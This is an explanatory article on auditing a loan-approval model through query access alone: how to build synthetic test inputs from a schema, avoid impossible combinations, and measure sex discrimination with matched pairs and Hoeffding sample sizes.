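# Auditing a model with artificial inputs when the real input distribution is unknown

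## What the auditor is given and what is missing

An algorithm audit examines an automated decision system to find out whether it is lawful, fair, safe or accurate. Regulators, journalists, academics and paid consultants audit systems that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or recommend videos. What they can learn depends heavily on what the system's owner lets them see. Some auditors work inside the company with access to the code and training data, while others receive only documents.

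Many auditors can send inputs to a model and read its answers, and they know which variables it takes, but they have never seen a real record. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) calls this position "model access". In its notation, f is the model, an input x is one value for each variable, and f(x) is the answer. An auditor with model access can obtain f(x\*) for an artificial input x\*. The owner may also provide some metadata, such as the names, types and ranges of the variables (the schema). The auditor has no information about how the real data are distributed, and so has to invent every test case or generate it at random.

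Owners have good reasons to prefer this arrangement. Koshiyama and colleagues note that it requires only an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), with no data-sharing agreement, and that the auditor can automate most of the work. Auditors, however, rarely choose it. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) observe in *P2NIA* that platforms withhold their data distribution, citing privacy or trade secrecy, and an outsider cannot get around this.

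### A loan model

Take an imaginary bank that uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes seven variables and returns "approve" or "refuse". The bank has given the auditor a login for the API and this schema:

| Variable | Type | Permitted values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | category | female, male |
| Age | whole number | 18–90 |
| Employment status | category | employed, self-employed, unemployed, retired |
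| Income | pounds per year | 0–200,000 |
| Years in current job | whole number | 0–50 |
| Savings | pounds | 0–100,000 |
| Amount requested | pounds | 1,000–50,000 |

Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. If all sums of money go up in steps of £1,000, the schema allows about 30 billion different applications. At a thousand queries a second, the auditor would need nearly a year to send them all. The schema also doesn't show which of these applications anyone has ever submitted.

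### Seven levels of access

Model access is Level 2 in a scheme of seven. Each level adds something to what the auditor holds.

| Level | What the auditor has | Analyses that Koshiyama and colleagues place there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Process access | No contact with the model; documents and checklists | Checklists |
| 2. Model access | Calls to f on artificial inputs, perhaps a schema | Adversarial attacks, adversarial fairness tests, feature relevance, partial dependence, statistical disclosure |
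| 3. Input access | The real inputs from training and validation | Bias in outcome, surrogate explanations, synthetic data, membership inference |
| 4. Outcome access | Also the true outcomes for those inputs | Bias in opportunity, accuracy of explanations, drift analysis |
| 5. Parameter control | Also the power to recalibrate the model | Stability of the model, its explanations and its bias measures |
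| 6. Learning goal | Also the objective the developer trained the model to meet | Stress tests, trade-offs between bias and loss |
| 7. White box | Everything the developer has | Model selection, validation and security review |

Among the Level 2 entries, an adversarial attack is a search for inputs, often only slightly altered ones, that the model gets wrong. An adversarial fairness test uses the same kind of search to find discrimination. Feature relevance measures how much the model's answers depend on each variable, and partial dependence is the average answer as one variable changes across its range while the others keep their values. Statistical disclosure covers attempts to extract private information from the model's answers. Most of these methods borrow their approach from computer security, where the tester acts as an attacker, who needs to find only one weakness and doesn't need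 to know how common it is.

The scheme lists bias in outcome, which compares how often two groups get the favourable answer, at Level 3, one level above this auditor's. It lists bias in opportunity, which compares the groups' error rates, at Level 4. So this auditor's list doesn't cover the question most people would ask first about a loan model, whether women get fewer loans than men. Koshiyama and colleagues also give credit scoring as the typical application for Level 4, and they recommend black-box auditing only where the risks are low to medium. An auditor who has to judge a loan model from Level 2 therefore has less access than the scheme would prescribe.

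Koshiyama and colleagues offer the scheme as a taxonomy, with no experiments to support where they place each technique. They allow that a technique from a higher level can work at a lower one if the auditor accepts extra assumptions and some inaccuracy. They also have a commercial interest. Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and assurance of AI systems, and the 2024 paper forecasts exponential growth for algorithm auditing. Such a company has reason to favor a scheme that matches a service to every degree of secrecy. But they go against that interest in placing outcome bias where they do, because they concede that the audit that is easiest to sell cannot provide the subgroup comparisons many clients need. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, calls for such comparisons, and Koshiyama and colleagues read it as requiring Level 4.

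Level 2 access has still produced findings. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) matches past audits by outsiders to the levels of access. It places Bloomberg's audit of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a study of discrimination in online advertising and a study of radicalisation on YouTube at model access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an informative audit, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough.

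### What "black box" means in the literature

Koshiyama and colleagues label Level 2 "black box", but papers on black-box auditing often do not apply to the loan auditor. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, complain that many academic works use the term while assuming knowledge of what is inside the box. One of the most common assumptions, they say, is that the auditor's test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. An auditor who has never seen a record cannot ensure that they do.

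The meaning of "black box" varies between papers. In *Access Denied* (2025), a black-box auditor observes a sample of the system's inputs and outputs, which our loan auditor does not have. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (2022), the auditor queries the model freely but also knows the learning algorithm, its settings, the size of the training set and a public reference distribution, such as that of the US population. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, repeat the seven levels, including "fictitious input", but define a black box as a system where the auditor has no access to the model at all. Koshiyama and colleagues mention that some authors use the label for Level 4, where the auditor has real inputs and real outcomes.

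Work on large general-purpose models has its own terms for auditor access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as querying a model through an external interface and observing its outputs, and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The definition does not mention data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses three levels, compared with Koshiyama and colleagues' seven. It pairs black-box, grey-box and white-box access to the model with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information.

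One should therefore check the data assumption in a "black-box" paper before relying on its guarantee. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) makes this easy to check because it treats querying the model separately from sampling from the distribution of its inputs. Its term "black-box sampling" means collecting fresh real cases, so "black-box" there does not mean query access alone. The loan auditor can query the model but cannot sample from that distribution.

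Le Merrer and Tredan apply the strictest standard, counting any knowledge of the input space, even the schema, as prior knowledge. They point out that YouTube's recommender takes thousands of input features and that outside audits use only a fraction of them. They also think it unrealistic to assume that a platform will never try to game its audit. From here on, "query access" includes the optimistic assumption that the auditor is querying the same model that makes decisions about real customers.

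### The missing distribution

The input distribution, P, is how often each combination of values occurs among the cases the model handles in use. For the bank, that means how often it receives a request for £10,000 from a 34-year-old employed woman with a £31,000 income, six years in her job and £4,000 in savings, and likewise for every other combination.

A joint distribution covers whole combinations of values. A marginal distribution covers one variable and ignores the rest, such as the share of applicants at each age. Marginals do not determine the joint. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 50 are under 40 and 50 have spent less than five years in their job. These same marginals would result if 45 people were both under 40 and new in their job, 45 were neither, and each mixed group had five, or if all four groups had 25. The schema contains less information than the marginals, since an age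 range of 18–90 leaves open whether most applicants are 25 or 60.

The support of P is the set of input combinations with a probability above zero. It is smaller than the set the schema allows. A 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job is an impossible input, but it passes the schema's checks because each value is permitted on its own. An 18-year-old with £100,000 in savings is rare but possible, so it belongs to the support.

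Writers easily confuse P with the distribution of the training data. The two published versions of the seven levels differ on this point. In *Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven wrote that the Level 2 auditor has no information about the distributions of the "input data"; the 2024 version has "training data" instead. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use one symbol for both the platform's input distribution and the data behind its model. This does no harm in the many experiments where the two distributions coincide.

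At a bank, the training distribution can differ from P. The bank learns whether a loan went well only if it granted the loan, so its training records may leave out everyone it turned away, while P includes everyone who applies. It may also have trained the model on branch customers and then opened a phone app that attracts students. P determines how many people a given behaviour affects. The training distribution helps determine where the model extrapolates, meaning where it returns answers in a region with little or no training data. The loan auditor has neither distribution. Moving up to Level 3 would supply the training and validation inputs, which may or may not resemble P.

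An auditor who draws artificial inputs at random is drawing from some test distribution, Q, whether or not they thought about it. Picking every age from 18 to 90 equally often is a choice of Q, and it yields as many applicants aged 89 as aged 35. The auditor knows Q completely, but Couteau and colleagues remark that an evaluation rarely aims to assess a model on the synthetic distribution itself.

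### Four kinds of claim

What the auditor needs depends on what they will claim in the report. Let B(x) equal 1 if the behaviour of interest appears at input x, and 0 otherwise.

An existence claim is a claim that B(x) = 1 for at least one x. For example, an auditor might claim that there are two applications, identical except for sex, and that the model approves one and refuses the other. Two queries can establish this. If the claim is about people who could really apply, the auditor must also argue that the inputs lie in the support of P, and common knowledge is often enough to settle that. But to show by queries alone that no such pair exists, the auditor would have to send all 30 billion applications.

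A domain share is the average of B(x) when x is drawn from Q, for example "in 4% of the pairs we generated, the answer changes with sex". To estimate it, the auditor needs an explicit Q and enough random draws from it, but no real data. With a thousand draws, the estimate falls within about three percentage points of the true share 19 times out of 20, and halving that margin takes four times as many draws.

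A population rate is the same average with P in place of Q: "the model refuses 38% of the women who apply". Now the auditor needs a sample of real applications or some trustworthy description of P, because common combinations count for more in the average than rare ones. The group gap belongs here too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write the best-known version, demographic parity, as

|P(f(x) = 1 given A = 1) − P(f(x) = 1 given A = 0)|

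where 1 is the favourable answer, A marks the group and P is the input distribution, so the auditor must also know each applicant's group. Real cases have their own price. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates not too close to 0 or 1, the number of fresh cases an auditor must collect grows with the inverse square of the precision wanted, and that no amount of help from the model's owner in evaluating those cases brings it down.

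To measure correctness, an auditor compares the model's output, f(x), with what really happened, y. Koshiyama and colleagues define a model's expected loss as the average penalty for the mismatch between y and f(x) over real pairs (x, y), which in practice means an average over a validation set. The auditor therefore needs real inputs with known outcomes, but for some inputs the outcome does not exist. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody can know how a rejected job candidate would have performed. Similarly, a bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an invented applicant has no repayment record. The nearest substitute is an expert's judgement of what the right answer would have been. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call access to true outcomes a strong assumption and say that a regulator typically has to rely on domain expertise instead.

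## Building test inputs from variable names, types and ranges

The loan auditor has a login and a schema of seven variables, and must use them to build useful test applications. The auditor establishes what each field means, learns how the interface handles invalid values, and records which combinations cannot occur, then chooses a design, runs it and logs every query. The design determines the test distribution Q, and therefore how to interpret any average of the model's outputs.

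### Fields, codes and bad values

A schema can be correct and still leave out details the auditor needs to build test inputs. For "years in current job", an applicant eight months into a job might count as 0 or 1. An unemployed applicant might get a 0, a blank, or the years spent in their last job. Income could be before or after tax, and could belong to one person or a household. The API may expect "self-employed", "SE" or the number 2, and a wrong guess could return an error or, worse, a decision for a retired applicant instead. Only the bank can answer most of these questions, so the auditor should ask them in writing before submitting any inputs.

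The auditor can settle other questions by experiment. When income is blank, the bank's software might return an error, substitute £0, substitute an average from its records, or pass the blank to a model trained on data that included blanks. Suppose the auditor varies only the income on one application and finds that the model refuses it at £27,000 and approves it at £28,000. Finding this change takes about ten queries, one at each end of the income range and eight that each halve the remaining gap. The auditor then sends the same application with the income blank. An approval rules out £0 as the substitute. A refusal rules out any substitute of £28,000 or more, as long as the model approves the application at every income above that. The same method works for ages of 17 and 91, and for codes such as −1 and 999, which many databases use for "unknown".

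Sending the same valid application several times is also useful. If the answers differ, either the model has a random element or the bank changed it during the audit, so comparing two applications requires more than one answer to each.

### Impossible applications

The variables' ranges don't show how the variables are related, so drawing each one independently can produce impossible combinations. Suppose the auditor draws age uniformly from 18–90 and years in job uniformly from 0–50, both in whole years. There are 73 ages and 51 job lengths, so 73 × 51 = 3,723 equally likely pairs. If nobody starts work before 16, an applicant of age a can have at most a − 16 years in a job. The number of impossible job lengths at that age is 50 − (a − 16) = 66 − a, which falls from 48 at age 18 to 1 at age 65. The total is 48 + 47 + … + 1 = 1,176 impossible pairs, or 31.6% of the 3,723.

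Another rule makes many more of the draws impossible. If the bank records 0 years in the job for anyone unemployed or retired, and the auditor draws the four employment statuses equally often, then half of all applications should have exactly 0 years, but only one in 51 of those does. About 35% of the draws satisfy both rules.

Impossible inputs distort the domain share. Under the first rule alone, if the behaviour appears in 10% of possible applications and 40% of impossible ones, an auditor who ignores the rule will report nearly 20% instead of 10%. The model may well behave oddly on impossible inputs, since it is extrapolating there.

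The auditor should make a rule hard only if the combination it excludes cannot occur. A rule against 18-year-olds with large savings would remove those who inherited money, and a model may handle such unusual applicants badly. Even the rule about retired applicants is wrong if the bank stores the length of their last job, which is one more reason to ask about the fields first.

A generator can enforce a rule in two ways, and *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its generator, GenScript, is a program that a language model writes from a statistical profile of a real table. GenScript discards any candidate record that breaks an inequality and draws again, but when one value determines another, it calculates the second from the first.

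Throwing records away changes Q. An 18-year-old has three permitted job lengths (0, 1 and 2) and a 70-year-old has all 51, so after rejection a 70-year-old appears 17 times as often as an 18-year-old. Applicants under 40 make up 30% of the uniform draws but only 12% of those that remain. To keep every age equally common, the auditor can draw age first and then pick a job length from those the age allows. Both procedures produce only possible pairs, but they will give different domain shares for the same model, so the auditor has to report which one they used.

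Generators that learn from real data also break rules. Zhao and colleagues tested three of them on Adult, a widely used table of US census records that stores education twice, as a diploma and as a number. Only 16 diploma-number pairs are possible. All three trained generators produced rows outside the 16, while GenScript, which had the rule written into it, produced none. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) fine-tuned language models on real samples, and only 90.8% to 95.3% of the generated records were feasible, depending on the order in which the model filled in the attributes. The rules are also harder for the loan auditor to find. GenScript uses a language model to infer possible rules from column names and statistics, then checks each one against the real table. The auditor has no such table, so needs somebody who knows lending to identify the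 rules.

### Grids, random draws and covering arrays

To build a full grid, the auditor picks a few values of each variable and queries the model with every combination. For the loan model, five values each of age, income, years in job, savings and amount, with both sexes and all four employment statuses, make 5⁵ × 2 × 4 = 25,000 queries. At a thousand queries a second, this takes 25 seconds, and the auditor can then make claims about every combination on the grid without sampling error. These claims don't cover values between the grid points. The number of queries also multiplies with each new variable, so ten variables with five values each require 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 queries.

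Uniform random draws pick each variable's value independently, with every permitted value equally likely. The auditor chooses the number of queries, and adding variables does not raise it. This is the natural design for estimating a domain share, but it is poor at finding rare behaviour. If one input in a thousand triggers a fault, a thousand draws will miss it 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 draws. The simulated population also depends on the scale used for the draws. Drawing income evenly from £0 to £200,000 gives about 80% of applicants more than £40,000, while drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale would produce much lower incomes from the same schema.

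Latin hypercube sampling spreads a small number of tests more evenly over each variable's range than independent draws do. For n tests, the auditor divides each range into n slices, uses every slice once, and shuffles each variable's slices independently to combine them into test inputs. With 73 tests, every age from 18 to 90 appears once, whereas 73 independent draws would miss about 27 of the ages. If each variable affects the model's answer mostly separately from the others, averages vary less from sample to sample for the same number of queries. The method still pairs values at random, so impossible combinations of age and job length appear about as often as with independent draws.

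A covering array of strength t is a table of tests in which every combination of values of any t variables appears in at least one row. To cover every pair of values (t = 2) when each variable has five values, the array needs at least 25 rows, because any two variables have 25 pairs of values. For up to six variables, 25 rows are also enough. We can build such an array for six variables by numbering the values 0 to 4, making one row for each pair (i, j), and filling the columns with the remainders of i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j after division by 5. Any two columns then contain each pair of values exactly once.

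Ten variables need a few more rows. Five of those columns can each be used twice, as an original and a copy. The only missing pairs are then those where a column and its own copy have different values. There are 20 such pairs (x, y), and each needs one extra row, with x in every original and y in every copy. The total is 45 rows, compared with 9,765,625 for all possible combinations. Better constructions may need fewer, but NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

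For the loan model, the 25 rows can include the five numerical variables and employment status, with one status repeated as the fifth value. Submitting each row once for a woman and once for a man takes 50 queries, compared with 25,000 for the grid. Arrays of higher strength need far more rows. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 rows that covers every combination of values for any four of ten six-valued variables.

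Covering arrays come from software testing, where there is evidence that testing combinations of a few parameters catches most faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two parameters together caused another 30%, and three or fewer caused almost 90% in total. A trained model may differ, because it can add up small contributions from all seven variables and change its answer only when five of those contributions are in the same direction.

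Deleting a row because it contains an impossible combination, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in a job, also deletes the row's 14 other pairs, some of which may appear in no other row. The auditor therefore needs a tool that excludes such combinations while building the array. Because the rows are not random draws, the share of them that the model refuses does not estimate the share of the domain it would refuse.

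Finally, the auditor can write typical profiles by hand, such as a 34-year-old nurse who earns £31,000 and wants £10,000 for a car. Each profile takes a few minutes to write, so there will be dozens rather than thousands. They suit existence claims because such a person could clearly apply. But who gets tested depends on the auditor's idea of a typical applicant. Informal methods like this may be common. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairness testing at a South American software company relied heavily on ad hoc, iterative approaches, based on interviews with 22 people who work on AI projects there.

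### Populations from public statistics

None of these designs is meant to resemble the bank's customers. An auditor who wants a more realistic Q can start from public statistics, which often give totals for each variable but much less information about how the variables combine. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) rescales a starting table until its totals match the public ones.

Suppose that, according to public figures, 60 of every 100 people are under 40 and 60 have spent less than five years in their job. The auditor also has an old survey of 100 people that cross-tabulates age and job length. IPF multiplies the survey counts in each age group by the number that makes the group's total match the public figure, then does the same for each job-length group. The second step changes the age totals, so IPF repeats both steps until both sets of totals match.

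| | Under 40, under 5 years | Under 40, 5 years or more | 40 or over, under 5 years | 40 or over, 5 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old survey | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| After matching age totals | 45 | 15 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| After matching job totals | 52.3 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 27.6 |
| Final table | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| No survey: start with equal cells | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Final table from equal cells | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

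After five rounds, every cell is within 0.1 of its final value. Both final tables match the public totals, but one has 10 people under 40 who have held their job for a long time and the other has 24.

The difference comes entirely from the starting table. If the four cells are a, b, c and d, in the order of the columns, multiplying an age group or a job-length group by a constant leaves the odds ratio ad/bc unchanged, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The survey has an odds ratio of 30 × 50 / (10 × 10) = 15, and so does its final table. The equal cells have an odds ratio of 1, which means age and job length are unrelated, and they remain unrelated after fitting to the totals. A cell that starts at zero also stays at zero, because fitting only multiplies the cells.

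So the auditor needs a starting table, and the fitting will not correct a poor one. The totals may also describe the wrong population, because census figures cover all adults, while P covers only people who ask this bank for a loan.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, combine separate tables that share a variable. One table might hold occupation, savings and loan outcome, and another occupation and race. They say plainly that the problem is ill-posed without further assumptions, because many joint distributions fit both tables. Their simplest assumption is that, once the shared variable is known, the rest of one table is independent of the rest of the other:

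p(savings, outcome, occupation, race) = p(occupation) × p(savings, outcome given occupation) × p(race given occupation)

On the Adult data, the synthetic records were close to the real ones, and the paper reports that fairness measures computed on such records closely match those from real data. But the shared variable in the Adult results was "relationship", which nearly determines a person's sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". A loan auditor who linked tables by employment status would be assuming that employed women and employed men have the same incomes and savings, which removes much of the difference the audit is meant to detect. The method also uses an internal dataset from the company, which the loan auditor doesn't have.

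### Measuring realism

Researchers have ways to measure how lifelike artificial records are. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, a method for finding discriminatory pairs, complain that earlier methods produce cases such as a loan to a 10-year-old. They name three measures of what they call naturalness:

- Nearest-neighbour distance. For each artificial record, find the closest real record, and average those distances.
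- Correlation. Calculate Pearson's correlation for each pair of variables in the artificial records and again in the real ones, and compare.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For one variable, let F(v) be the share of artificial records with a value of v or less, and G(v) the same share among real records. The statistic is the largest gap |F(v) − G(v)| over all v.

All of these measures need real records. The loan auditor can calculate F and the correlations in the invented applications, but not G or the correlations in real applications. If half the bank's applicants were under 35, a uniform draw of ages would have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of at least 0.27, because only 17 of the 73 permitted ages are under 35. Xiao and colleagues give the tester data samples even in their "black-box" setting.

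The measures miss some differences even for people who have the data. The two fitted tables above have identical totals, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between them is zero for both variables. Zhao and colleagues found that none of their standard quality measures detected the impossible education pairs. An auditor without the data could compare invented records with a public survey, which would measure how closely the records resemble the people surveyed.

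*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) examined several test generators and classified an average of 42% of their tests as invalid, including every test from the worst generator. The usual measures of test coverage did not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones, so a tester who aims for higher coverage may collect more invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) found a smaller share of invalid inputs across five generators and three classification tasks. Automated validators accepted 84% of the inputs, though some of these no longer had the label the tester expected.

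The two figures come from different generators and different definitions of validity, so they don't show that generators improved in a year. The 2021 study judged validity with a model of the training distribution, which the loan auditor cannot build. Riccio and Tonella also used 220 human assessors. People can help a loan auditor too, by marking the absurd applications in a sample, but they will be better at spotting a 20-year-old with 30 years in a job than at noticing that the sample has too many people with high savings.

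### Records from language models

A language model is trained on a lot of text about people, jobs and money, so it might supply the relationships between variables that a schema lacks. The two common approaches are to have the model generate the records directly or write a program that samples them.

Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) worked in conditions closest to the loan auditor's in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 questions from a US health survey with their answer codes, and asked for records representative of adults in Colorado and Mississippi. The prompt contained no real records or target figures. They then compared the results with the real survey, using a divergence that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average over the 14 variables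 ranged from 0.022 to 0.046. The distribution of sex matched almost perfectly, and both models reproduced Colorado's better general health. Health insurance had the worst match, with a divergence of 0.129.

GPT-4.1's records contained no uninsured people. The uninsured were still missing after Anderson and colleagues fitted the records to census totals with IPF, because IPF rescales existing counts and leaves zeros unchanged. Averages over a whole table hide this kind of gap. A loan auditor using such records would never test anyone from the missing group and could not detect the omission from the records alone.

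The method could do better than this, because the prompt was deliberately minimal and newer models may know more. It might also do worse on data such as a bank's applicants. The survey is famous and public, so the models had probably seen material about it in training, which would not be true of the applicants. Anderson and colleagues also checked mostly one variable at a time, so their good averages don't show whether the variables combine correctly.

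Asking a language model for several records at once can distort the relationships between variables. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had language models answer survey questions for 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, with either one or ten respondents per request. Asking for ten raised the average error in the correlations by 48–58% for Qwen3.8-27B and by 114–127% for Llama-3.3-70B, mainly by making the correlations too strong. Earlier answers in the same request influenced later ones. Anderson and colleagues asked for 75 records at a time, but asking for one is better if the auditor's budget allows it.

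More variables make the task harder. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) used OpenAI's o1 models to produce 1,000 intensive-care records with 83 variables each. Their simplest prompt showed the model an example of the real data. More elaborate prompts cut the average divergence of single variables from the real data from 0.58 to 0.30, but the records were still of little use for prediction. A classifier trained on them to predict deaths among real patients scored between 0.48 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models cope with small sets of variables and struggle as the number rises. The loan auditor has only seven variables, so that task is easier.

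The program-writing approach is much cheaper. In *FASTGEN* (Nguyen, Schafft and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each field's description and writes a short script that draws values for it. The company behind the method estimates that 100,000 records cost about 10 cents this way, against $55 when the model writes every record. For numerical fields, the scripts' output was closer to the real distribution than directly written records on seven of eight datasets. However, the language model had access to 100 real values from each field to improve the description first. The scripts also tend to drop rare categories. Because each field has its own script, the scripts don't keep years in a job consistent with age, so the auditor will again get impossible applications unless they add the rules by hand.

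GenScript works from a full statistical profile of the real table, including correlations, and writes rules and dependencies into its program. It still came last of four generators on all four datasets at reproducing the relationships between pairs of columns. A program written from a schema alone has less information to work with.

Some tests are less relevant to the auditor than they look, because they rely on statistics the auditor may not have. *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (Barr, Rozman and Guo, 2025) describes its tables from GPT-4o as "zero-shot", with no access to real data. But the prompts listed means, standard deviations, ranges and correlations taken from the real data, and disguised the column names. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can follow a statistical description, though it made errors, such as two negative petal widths in one table of 150 flowers.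 *LLMSynthor* (2025) also relies on outside figures, because it steers the records that a language model proposes towards aggregate statistics. An auditor with good public totals could try this, provided the totals describe the right population.

Another language model cannot reliably judge whether the finished table looks real. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026), a small Llama model labeled 98.3% of tables real when they came from or imitated the Adult data, but labeled every table synthetic when the source was a different census dataset. The reasons it gave for the synthetic labels included a few very high incomes, which also appear in the real data. The models tested reported average confidence of 82–99% whether or not they were right.

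Machine-written records can still supply varied, readable profiles for existence claims, once the auditor has checked them against the rules. They are awkward for estimating a domain share, because the auditor can sample from the language model's distribution Q but cannot write Q down.

### Running the design and keeping a log

Before the main run, the auditor should send a few dozen applications and read the raw answers, since a misread code is easy to fix then. For every query, the auditor should then log the exact input, the design and random seed that produced it, the raw answer, and the time. The auditor should also record how many candidates were discarded and which rule each one broke. Without that record, nobody can reconstruct Q or work out how much a disputed rule changed the result.

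The auditor can also use the 50-row covering array for the loan model to detect changes during the run, by sending it at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the model has no random element and any of the 50 answers changes, the bank has altered the model or the software around it, and the auditor can use the times in the log to tell which results came before the change.

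## Changing one variable and comparing the answers

The auditor can test whether the loan model treats women and men differently by submitting one invented application twice, first with "female" and then with "male", and comparing the answers. The two inputs form a matched pair, identical except for the variable under test. If the model approves one and refuses the other, and does so again when the auditor repeats both queries, sex changed the decision.

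Software testers usually need an oracle, a source of correct answers to check a program's output against. The loan auditor has no oracle for a single application, because an invented applicant never repays or defaults. But the auditor can test a matched pair, two applicants who differ only in sex, without one. The right decision might be to approve both or refuse both, but if sex must not matter, approving one and refusing the other is wrong. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduces Themis, a tool that uses this comparison in place of an oracle.

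The auditor still has to choose the rule the answers should obey. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers that shares its title with the Themis paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list seven widely used definitions of fairness and warn that some definitions conflict. The one that fits a matched pair is "causal fairness", which requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the outcome.

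A pair of applications reveals less when the auditor sees only yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the bank's model calculates a whole-number score from 0 to 100, takes two points off for women, and approves applicants who reach 60. The decisions in a pair then differ only if the man scores exactly 60 or 61. An auditor who sees the scores will notice the deduction in the first pair, while one who sees only decisions may send hundreds of pairs before finding a difference. The second auditor can learn more by running the earlier search for an income threshold twice, once for the woman and once for the man. This might show that she needs an income of £31,000 while he needs £28,000.

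### Rules about order

Matched pairs can test any rule that links the answers to two related inputs. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For a loan model, two reasonable rules are that an approval must not become a refusal when only the applicant's income rises, or when only the amount requested falls.

These checks need few queries. If the auditor sends one application at ten different incomes, the answers allow 45 comparisons. The checks also test the assumption behind the threshold search. But a check in steps of £5,000 can miss a narrow dip, as when a model approves at £40,000, refuses at £42,000 and approves again at £45,000.

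Violations of an order rule are harder to interpret than a decision that flips when only the applicant's sex changes. The rule about sex comes from the law, but the rule about income comes from the auditor's understanding of lending, and the bank may have a reason to break it. For example, an 18-year-old who claims to earn £200,000 might trigger a fraud check. The auditor should therefore ask the bank to agree to the order rules before the test. Some variables, such as age, have no obvious rule, since few people would insist that a loan model always favour older applicants or always favour younger ones.

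### How Themis measures discrimination

One flipped pair supports the claim that flips occur. To estimate how common they are, Themis needs the program, a schema, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. It doesn't need real records, so the loan auditor could use it without modification.

Themis calculates a causal discrimination score for a chosen set of variables. The score is the fraction of all inputs allowed by the schema for which changing one or more of those variables, and nothing else, can change the program's output. In terms of the four claims set out earlier, this is a domain share, and Q gives every allowed input the same weight.

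A variable with more values has more chances to change the answer. Each application has one alternative sex but three alternative employment statuses, and it counts towards the employment score if any of the three changes the answer. A higher score for employment than for sex therefore doesn't show that the model relies on employment more.

Themis also calculates a group discrimination score, the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups in K. This score can be much lower than the causal score. If the model approves only the man in 6% of the loan pairs and only the woman in 5%, the group score is 6% − 5% = 1%, while the causal score is 6% + 5% = 11%. The group score can't exceed the causal score in this example because the difference between two nonnegative numbers is never larger than their sum, and Galhotra and colleagues prove that the same limit holds in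 general.

To estimate the causal score for sex, Themis repeats a short loop:

1. Draw an application at random, with every permitted value of each variable equally likely.
2. Query the model, or look up the answer if an earlier test used the same application.
3. Change the sex, query again, and record whether the answer changed.
4. After a minimum number of draws, calculate the margin of error and stop if it is small enough.

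For variables with more than two values, the third step is to try the other values one at a time until one changes the answer. The margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of draws so far, p is the share of those draws in which the answer changed, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%).

Themis can also search for every set of variables whose score exceeds a threshold. A model with 13 variables has 8,191 possible sets, but Themis doesn't have to test them all. If changing race alone flips the answer for 80% of inputs, then allowing both race and age to change must flip it for at least 80%, because changing race alone is still permitted. So once a set passes the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. At a threshold of 75%, this pruning cut the number of tests for causal scores by an average factor of 148. A few very large reductions raised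 that average; the geometric mean was 26, and for some systems the factor was only 1.2. Pruning doesn't help an auditor who only wants to test one set, such as sex alone.

### How many pairs to send

Themis's stopping rule relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when flips are rare. If the first 100 pairs contain no flips, then p = 0, the formula gives a margin of zero, and Themis stops if it has reached its minimum sample size, even though a model that flips on 3% of pairs has about a 5% chance of producing no flips in 100 draws. Themis also checks the margin after every draw, so it can stop when the margin is small by chance.

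Hoeffding's inequality avoids both problems if the auditor fixes the number of pairs in advance. For n independent draws, the probability that the observed share differs from the true share by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true share is. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor sets ε = 0.05 and requires

2e^(−2n × 0.0025) ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 pairs are enough. Testing sex therefore takes 1,476 queries. Under the normal approximation, 385 pairs would be enough even in the worst case, when half of them flip, so the guarantee requires roughly twice as many. A margin of one percentage point takes 18,445 pairs, which the loan auditor could send in under 40 seconds at a thousand queries a second.

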